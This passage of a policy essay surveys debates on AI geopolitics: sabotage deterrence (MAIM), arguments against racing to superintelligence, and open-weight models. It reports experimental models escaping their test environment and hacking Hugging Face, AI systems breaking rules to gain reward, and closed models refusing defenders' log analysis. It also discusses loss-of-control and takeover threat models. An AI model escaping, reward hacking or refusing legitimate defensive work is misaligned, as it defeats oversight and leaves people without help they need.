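A rival can threaten the right projects only if it can tell which ones are dangerous. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters so much, though the numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them.

Let *p* be the chance that a foreign project is dangerous, *L* the loss a rival suffers if a dangerous project goes ahead, and *c* the cost of attacking, including the risk of retaliation. Assume for now that attacks always work. By waiting, the rival expects to lose *p* × *L*; by attacking, it loses *c*. It therefore attacks when

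*p* × *L* > *c*.

With *L* = 100 and *c* = 10, the threshold is a 10% chance of danger.

Now suppose that 5% of projects are dangerous. A rival that knows only this attacks none of them. Suppose it then gains an intelligence service that flags 80% of dangerous projects but also 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, the service flags 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. A flagged project therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of being dangerous, or about 17%. This is above the threshold, so the rival attacks the flagged projects, and about five in six of them are harmless.

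The rival is not reckless to attack on weak evidence, because missing a dangerous project would harm it ten times as much as launching an attack.

Inspections could bring the false alarm rate down to 2%. Mistaken attacks would then fall from 190 to 19, and attacks would still stop just as many dangerous projects. A flagged project would have a 68% chance of being dangerous. The state under threat would also have more reason to stick to harmless research, because its chance of being attacked anyway would fall from 20% to 2%.

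Better information also allows rivals to be more cautious. If the target's threats of retaliation raise the expected harm from attacking to 20, the threshold for attacking rises to 20%. A rival with poor intelligence would never attack, because its alarms indicate only a 17% chance of danger. Its threat to attack would therefore be empty. A rival with good intelligence would still attack after an alarm.

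If leaders think their country's survival is at stake, so that *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 10, the threshold is 1%. The rival then attacks without waiting for an alarm, because even a project that its intelligence service has cleared has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. The service misses one dangerous project in five. The inspectors would have to miss fewer dangerous projects to change this result, and reducing false alarms would barely affect it. But an attack that might start a nuclear war could do about as much harm as the danger it removes, and then almost no evidence would justify it.

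### What rivals can see, and where they draw the line

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers, gives reasons to expect both false alarms and missed advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence when it was actually preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a new model design, which a satellite cannot photograph. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials partly because it needed much less computing than they expected.

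Arnold adds that research is spread over many laboratories, that governments might release false information about their progress, and that spying on a project looks much like stealing from it. A fast breakthrough would make these problems worse and could revive Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, this time over data centres instead of missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these problems come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would spy on and misjudge each other even without MAIM. They are right about the spying. But a government that overestimates a rival will waste money if it has no plan to attack, and may start a war if it has a standing threat of sabotage. Their answer therefore succeeds only if states would attack even without MAIM.

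They also expect inspections to improve matters over time. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of attack gives states the leverage to demand inspections. In its essay, MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can make a believable threat about it. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is so lax that espionage can provide this information until inspections begin. If so, the early years would be the most dangerous, because states would already be making threats while still having poor information about their rivals.

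Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a threshold that would trigger sabotage. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI takes over research from humans one task at a time. A government could advance in steps that are each too small to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja set their red line at fully autonomous research by a huge fleet of AI systems. Abecassis thinks this is too late, since superintelligence might follow before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years to respond.

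They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Vague threats can therefore coexist with restraint, though the restraint may have other causes. The comparison is also imperfect because a blackout has an obvious beginning, unlike a gradual change in how a company does its research.

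Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily, but a line there would delay many of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the same inspections could support earlier red lines if theirs proved too late. The two sides still disagree about how much useful AI a government should give up for a wider margin of safety.

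### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at the American policy research institute RAND, made one of the earliest replies to the plan. They argued in 2025 that a state gains little by obeying the threat. It loses its AI programme whether it gives in or races and is attacked, so it may as well race and hope to keep the programme.

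Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that continues its project. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. More persuasively, they would tie the threat to particular kinds of research. A state that gave up only autonomous AI research would keep its ordinary AI industry, so it would lose much less by complying than by being attacked. This answer depends on rivals being able to distinguish autonomous AI research from ordinary AI work, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

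The critics also doubt that the attacks would do enough damage. Mazarr, looking back at the RAND commentary, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays, since developers can go back to earlier copies of a model. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He calls this a limited sample, and players in a game do not face real losses.

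Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and relies on fragile supply chains. Protecting these would take years and slow the project down. This is a good argument that sabotage could buy time, which may be all that a rival a few months behind needs, but a weaker argument that it could stop a government willing to rebuild.

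In the example, if an attack has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. The rival would then ignore alarms with a 17% chance of being correct, which it acted on before. Doubts about whether sabotage would work therefore make mistaken attacks less likely, but they also make the threat of sabotage easier to dismiss.

Nuclear deterrence may also discourage sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and they think China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as proof that vague warnings deter. If they are right, that threat should also deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

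### Whether states would attack at all

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten one another's AI projects and recommends making those threats more orderly. Much of the September reply assumes this prediction is correct, since it blames the dangers of MAIM on a contest that would happen regardless.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give reason to doubt it. They examined three ways the approach of AGI might tempt states into a preventive attack, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. In the MAIM scenario, the state that is behind attacks the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, keeping data centres vulnerable could help the leader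 stay ahead.

The September reply does not discuss their paper. Its most relevant remark is that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Neither side can test its forecast, because no state has yet been in this position.

Leaders' beliefs about AI would matter as much as its capabilities. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees an uncomfortable choice for people who advise governments, because the obvious thing to do is explain how powerful AI may become, but leaders who are convinced may be more willing to fight over it. MAIM has the same difficulty, since it works only if governments take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten each other.

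Delaney tried to quantify the prediction in December 2025. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the calculation probably misses successes in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race. China would then not need to attack, so the second condition would fail even though deterrence had worked.

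Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon sites in the two countries in March 2026, forcing them offline and disrupting banking and payments. Wildeford and Delaney had described missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, but the norm against them now looks weaker. However, these were cloud computing sites in countries without nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether China would strike an AI project in the United States.

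In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, urged Washington to study ways of preventing China from reaching AGI first, including espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes. Stokes, a former White House official, wanted agencies to work out what intelligence would justify such steps. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called striking data centres over their possible future uses "the height of recklessness". The report supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that security experts will come to think in these terms. It also fits Burdette and Demelash's finding, because the country considering an attack is the one in the lead.

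### Resilience as an alternative

RAND's 2026 paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the AI race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the game less stable. Repeating the game also makes it less stable, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. The results depend on the model's assumed payoffs, but they suggest that sabotage could become routine without deterring anyone.

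Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, from early 2026, the United States and China would watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks and accidents, and formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In April, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposed making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is for the United States to withstand the transition to AGI however it goes, not to win the race or slow it.

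Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives either side complete dominance. He says neither government seems to expect such a moment, but concedes that a sharp threshold could change this. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to produce such a threshold.

Mazarr would harden, disperse and conceal data centres, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque and heavily protected race would cause panic. The example suggests that both sides are partly right. Hardening a site makes an attack less likely to work, so a rival needs stronger evidence before it tries. Concealing a site weakens the rival's evidence, which leads to more false alarms and more missed projects. A government could harden its data centres and still let inspectors in, but its rivals would have to trust the inspections and would have much less power to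 stop what the inspectors found.

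## The case for restraint: why racing is the danger

Proponents of MAIM expect rival states to restrain one another with threats. Other writers see the race itself as the main danger and want each government to restrain its own side voluntarily.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

These writers are responding to a proposal from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November, made 32 recommendations, and the top one was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commission used AGI to mean systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain, and it gave the Pentagon a role in the project. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling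 for a militarised race on "threadbare" evidence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case for a government-led project that June, in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that states with superintelligence would completely dominate states without it, so the United States had to build it before China did. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of that lead to make its systems safe, while a country that is barely ahead cannot slow down without risking its lead. He thought Washington could then use its advantage to set up an international safety regime.

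Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. China would have to refrain from attacking the project before the United States finished it. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. The plan also needs an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

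A Manhattan Project would put the state in charge of frontier AI. Both sides therefore accept a large role for government but disagree about what it should do with its power.

### Turning the racers' assumptions against them

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman grant the assumptions behind the race and argue that they make racing a mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

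1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. Governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. Each government therefore has a reason to get there first. This is the case for racing.
4. For the same reasons, each government should see a rival's project as a threat to its survival, and may attack before the project succeeds.
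5. A state that lost control of its system would face something stronger than any army.
6. Whoever controlled the system could overpower everyone else in their own country.
7. A state that races must get past all of these dangers before it wins anything.

A rival that has not noticed what superintelligence means might not attack a racing state, but it would not be racing either. The racing state could not rely on secrecy, because its data centres would be too large to hide. A rival might also hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is too close to leave the safety margin Aschenbrenner wants. If China can steal the work through spying, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

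This shows that a rival would have a motive to attack, but not that it would attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that provoking full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as losing the race, but they think China might gamble on a limited strike with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Burdette and Demelash estimate that the risk of war is low, which counts against this.

To give a decisive advantage, an AI system would have to outclass every other frontier system of its time as well as every army, which implies a very fast jump in ability. Methods that controlled the previous system might then fail, and the new system's developers would have little time to invent others. This argument doesn't depend on any general estimate of how hard AI is to control.

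The sixth step is aimed at people who want to race on behalf of democracy. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, it would also let the company, project leader or security agency controlling it dominate the United States. A coup would become much easier, and a secret crash programme would give the public no say in preventing one.

### If the advantage comes gradually

This argument depends heavily on its first premise. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would probably not give one state a decisive advantage if military power improved gradually, because other states could build their own systems and keep up. A leading state might still gain such an advantage over many years, but they think this is unlikely because its rivals would see the danger early and the technology would spread.

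If AI advances gradually, the case for racing is weaker, but so is most of the case against it. A rival has less reason to attack at any given moment, and engineers have more time to learn from failures. Gradual progress does less to weaken the argument that racing threatens liberty. Citizens have no AI programme of their own, so a government's advantage over them could become overwhelming even if it grew slowly.

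The argument therefore counters people who expect a sudden, decisive advantage. It does not address the more common view in Washington, which Katzke and Futerman treat as distinct, that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race to AGI would bring a decisive advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, they imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to keep because followers can train on a leader's outputs or steal its model. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a common five-level scale, on which only level five would stop a determined major power.

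An intelligence explosion could open a large gap anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody would control the winning system. This is a good reply, but it will only persuade people who think control is difficult.

### How much trust restraint requires

Advocates of racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their critics describe it as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. There, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from the first description to the second by revising the value of each outcome to a state:

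| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. In the second row, a race is worse for everyone, but racing is still each side's best choice, so warnings about the danger of a race are not enough to change what a self-interested government should do. That changes only when racing alone becomes less attractive than mutual restraint. The table may understate the case for restraint, because it subtracts the dangers only where both sides race, and a lone racer could also lose control.

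If the numbers in the last row were real measurements, a state should hold back whenever it thought its rival was at least one-third likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman instead assign each state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 1 if both race. With those values, a state should hold back if it sees just over an 11% chance that its rival will too. This is why they say inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

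Another example in the paper is less favorable to restraint. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they should build it. To prefer restraint, they would need to be more than 90% sure that China would hold back.

In this example, restraint is better only if a rival is less likely to go ahead than one's own project is to end in disaster. Adding the risks of war and tyranny to the 10% risk would reduce the trust required. Restraint therefore depends on rival leaders believing that racing is very dangerous. A leader who thinks the danger is small will want to be nearly certain that the other side will hold back.

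### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of racing into three kinds: being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control of AI.

At most one side can win a race, so the first danger is that the United States could lose. This is easy to overlook in a country that expects to win. By declaring a race, Washington could also push China to make a more serious effort than it otherwise would.

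They add that a race for AI would also be a race for Taiwan's chips, raising the stakes of a dispute over the island that could already lead to fighting. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of a preventive war but also the chance of precautions against losing control.

The third danger has no counterpart in earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations from the summer of 2026, including one into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to gain reward. They also cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If one reckless project is enough to cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the least cautious developer.

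Some evidence suggests that competition already makes developers less careful. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in a policy that it might relax its safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically described days or weeks of outside testing. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of this change but doubts that they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with problems they could have found.

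Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that more capable models are better subjects for safety research and can do some of it themselves. That could make up for part of the lost time, but addressing several of the dangers also requires treaties and laws, which models can't negotiate or pass.

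The risk of losing control of a superintelligence is the strongest reason to think rival governments might cooperate. Each would be glad to see the other fall behind, but neither would benefit if the other lost control.

### Whether China is racing

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China was not yet talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also saw less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from lighter regulation.

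Other observations support the same conclusion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries and that many leading models had open weights. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

The evidence for a race is thin. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, which falls well short of a national programme. However, some of the evidence against a race is ambiguous. A country that is behind may publish open-weight models to win users and still hope to take the lead. Public statements also reveal little about secret plans, although a project on the scale Katzke and Futerman describe would be hard to conceal.

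On balance, the public record supports the view that China had not begun a race for superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence of what China would do if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close. American behaviour is also mixed. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

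### How a state could show that it is holding back

Authors who favour restraint disagree about what states should refrain from doing. Katzke and Futerman want states not to build superintelligence. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium lets development continue, but he wants states not to attack each other's projects. He also wants the United States to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others. He expects a series of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, and thinks the two governments could cooperate against some of them.

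In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a harder case, in which the United States does gain overwhelming power through AI. They ask how it could convince rivals beforehand that it would not use that power to destroy them as independent states.

Making a large sacrifice as a gesture of goodwill would not be enough to show that a state is sincere. In ordinary diplomacy, such sacrifices are informative because only a sincere state will make them. Here an aggressive state has even more reason than a sincere one to make them, because it needs peace to last until it can dominate everyone. Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that fall only on a state that breaks its promise. In their model, an aggressive state gains *V* by using its power against a rival and loses *m* for breaking its word, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*.

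Ordinary penalties are unlikely to be that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominates the world has little need to care about its reputation abroad. Intentions can also change, since even a sincere president may be tempted and will eventually leave office.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several partial measures. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and remove the exceptions that let presidents delay reporting covert action. The Pentagon could stop withholding details of secret AI weapons programmes from most members of the defence and intelligence committees. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.

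Their more speculative ideas include keeping many American AI chips in a foreign country, so that country could destroy them if the United States attacked, and building weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They think Washington is very unlikely to accept such drastic measures today. Even the modest measures could backfire, because new rules for secret AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were coming.

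Full proof may not be necessary, though. Rivals will be unsure whether AI can give a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, and how the country would behave if it did. A little reassurance might lower their estimate of the danger enough that an attack no longer seems worthwhile.

Most of these measures restrain the US government itself, but its promises would mean little if American companies could ignore them. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as part of American state power. To reassure China, the United States would need legal control over its AI companies and legal limits on its own use of what they build.

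### The risk of holding back alone

A country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result in every row of the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, since a state's own choices affect what its rival does. This is fair, but leaders don't need certainty to prefer racing, and a 20% chance was enough in the example from *The Manhattan Trap*.

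A 2025 RAND model also treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Its results suggest that incentives will favour faster development until governments share an understanding of the global risks that lets them coordinate. The later RAND paper on equilibrium strategies found that adding accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. Both findings fit the arithmetic above, in which the outcome depends on how large leaders think the shared danger is.

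The objection is strongest against a unilateral halt and much weaker against unilateral safety work. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States fund safety research and share the results even with China, because the United States would also suffer if China lost control of a superintelligence. Doing so would reduce the American lead only slightly. They are less confident about a lasting ban, since better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

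### Whether faster progress could be more stable

The political scientist Sarah Kreps rejects the idea that speed is the problem. In her chapter of the same volume as Brundage's, she argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because no government knows what its rivals have or how they will react. She compares it to 1945–1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the period before AGI.

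She also expects AGI to help. It could model the effects of sanctions or a blockade and warn leaders about how a rival might interpret a move. Governments and companies would run their own simulations but agree on common methods for testing them, so adversaries would at least have similar expectations about what might lead to war.

Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed, since slow development with the same openness would provide much of the same clarity. She assumes that governments can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training runs, but a race gives them reasons to hide both. She admits that a state may be at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival does not.

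Racing shortens the period in which something can go wrong, but if it halves that period and more than doubles the risk in each year, the total risk goes up. The size of the benefit also depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps assumed 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, racing can save little time, and governments have very little time to agree on the openness that Kreps's argument requires.

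## The case for broad and decentralised access

Arms control, threats of sabotage and mutual restraint all require governments to have more power over advanced AI. Opponents of giving them that power think AI is safer when many people have access to it, or that tight control would do more harm than good.

The dispute became much more public in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration reportedly considered banning Chinese open models. According to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to oppose a ban. He shared Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by Microsoft's final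 count, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Washington debated the ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Supporters of open models often make four claims at once, about freedom, sovereignty, safety and competition with China. Someone can believe any one of them and reject the rest.

### Open, decentralised and unregulated

Open models are not necessarily decentralised, and models of either kind can still be regulated. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open-source" for models whose developers release the training data and code as well as the weights. Most "open" models don't meet that standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

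AI is decentralised if many people decide what it does. A free chatbot may have a billion users while one company sets its behaviour, and a few cloud companies may end up running an open model for nearly everyone. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that control lies mostly in the software wrapped around a model, which can be expensive to switch away from. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) warned in *Open-Access AI* that publishing a model's weights does not guarantee democratisation or accountability.

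Regulation is separate from openness, since a government could require safety tests of an open model and leave a closed one alone. Most people in this dispute want some rules. OpenAI signed the July letter, and within days its chief scientist signed another, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies among the second letter's signatories.

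### Freedom from companies and states

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her queries, a government can demand them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, her queries stay there and nobody can withdraw the model. Closed models also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people.

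Gladstein has seen activists use AI agents to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. In *Openness in AI development*, a post for the digital-rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) also argues that openness can give people more agency over AI.

Supporters of broad access can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and that companies are careless with it, yet still reject government control of it. A government in charge of the most capable AI could use it to watch, censor and police its own citizens. For people already living under a repressive government, that may be a worse danger than any that oversight would prevent.

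Open release gives the dissident privacy that a closed service can't guarantee, but it doesn't clearly make her stronger than the state, because the police can download the same model and have more computers to run it on. A government that blocks websites can also block the ones that host models, so she needs to have downloaded the model beforehand. Access is therefore less secure than Gladstein suggests when he writes that no one can stop a person from downloading a model.

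A more useful reply is that planning a protest doesn't take the most capable model, so governments could restrict only frontier models and leave hers alone. This would work for a while, but capable models get cheaper and smaller, and a fixed limit would eventually cover the kind of model she uses. Gladstein says that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the agents activists need, so activists would also lose out under a low limit.

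He asks why the top American AI companies and government officials oppose open weights, but that premise fits poorly with a year in which Google and OpenAI signed the letter and Washington dropped the ban. His argument applies better to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends that companies guard the weights of their most capable models.

### Renting and owning

An organisation that rents AI from a foreign supplier can lose access to it because of a dispute it has no say in. Forlini reports that in June 2026 US officials, citing security concerns, in effect made Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hospital abroad that had built its systems on either model would have had nobody to appeal to.

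Hrant Kostanyan calls this the difference between renting and owning, in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). He cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American businesses use through programming interfaces. An outage, a price rise or a change of policy at one of them would affect everyone who had built on it. Kostanyan compares this risk to the corn blight that spread through genetically similar American crops, and to the 2024 failure of the security company CrowdStrike's software, which disrupted computers around the world.

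Mozilla gives examples of what ownership allows. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code.

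People who argue for broad access are often happy for states to oversee AI, but object to which states would do it. Kissinger and Allison wanted the United States and China to agree on limits and then bring in other countries. Under that plan, a country that only rents its AI would have little influence over the terms.

But owning a model's weights removes only one kind of dependence. The owner still needs chips and data centres, and the United States hosts an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. The owner will also need a newer model in a year or so, and the original developer may decide not to publish one. In Mozilla's survey, developers named the cost of infrastructure and computing as their most common difficulty with open models.

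The effect of wider ownership on strategic stability depends on what the models can do. A Māori speech model does not threaten any country's nuclear forces. But if ten more governments owned models as capable as the frontier, each would have to judge what the other nine could do, which is the proliferation problem that nuclear treaties tried to contain. The sovereignty argument is much stronger for ordinary models than for frontier ones, though a government that wants to be secure from American pressure may not be satisfied with ordinary ones.

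### Safety through scrutiny

The signatories of the July letter also argue that openness makes AI safer. They say that many teams can test an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while outsiders cannot see when a closed model fails. They point to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. If they are right, a large community of researchers, and not only states, could do much of the work of managing the danger.

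They also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and an incident that same month gave them an example. Experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, the leading closed models refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards treated the work as hacking, so the staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Kostanyan, writing for the World Economic Forum, concludes that restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers.

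The incident is good evidence that closed development can be dangerous, since the attackers were a closed company's own unreleased models. It is weaker evidence for open release, because OpenAI or Anthropic could have given known security teams a version of their models that would read the logs, without anyone needing to publish one that attackers could also use.

The comparison with open-source software also fails when a fault needs repair. A business that runs faulty software wants the patch because the fault exposes it to attack. Someone who wants help with a bioweapon benefits from a fault in a model's safeguards and will keep the old copy, and researchers who publish a safer version cannot make that person install it. Scrutiny is still worthwhile because everyone else can learn from it what a model can do.

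Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a company statement. He agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and he opposes a ban. But he thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even if it went well. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions before release.

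Kostanyan proposes judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning how much new capability its release adds to what people can already get. This test is sensible for a single release but too lenient for a series of releases, because many small additions can add up to a large one.

Outside scrutiny doesn't require immediate publication. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as its safety is assured. That would give researchers time to find problems while the developer could still fix them for everybody.

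### Competition with China

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States banned or abandoned open-weight models, the rest of the world would use China's. Those users would not return to closed American models, because open ones are often cheaper and customers can adapt them and keep their data at home. Malicious users could still download open models, possibly more dangerous ones, and the United States would have lost the chance to improve them.

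Hedlin accepts that users can often strip the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can recall it. He wants the United States to develop safeguards that are harder to remove, and to share them even with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

He also expects American open models to help diplomacy, because the United States and China could agree on limits more easily if both had something to give up. If Washington proposed limits on open models but had none capable enough to be affected, Beijing could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to cripple China's industry. Boudreaux and colleagues give a similar reason for Moscow's rejection of the Baruch Plan, which seemed to lock in an American lead.

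Hedlin's case still calls for government involvement. He wants the federal government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and he wants suitable agencies to prefer open models when they buy AI. He also suggests that closed companies sell "distillation rights", which would let American open developers train on the outputs of the best closed models.

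Hedlin denies that a state can manage the danger by restricting its own companies while another country's companies keep publishing open models. This is a persuasive argument against a unilateral ban. But his own plan needs safeguards that survive tampering, and until somebody has them, a new American open model adds to the supply that worries him.

Competition for users also differs from competition for military power. Amodei points out that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the army and the security services. The popularity of open models in Africa or Europe would have little effect on such a project. He would rather deny China advanced chips and stop its companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. Publishing American weights could help the Chinese army, which can download them too.

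### Zuckerberg and the balance of power

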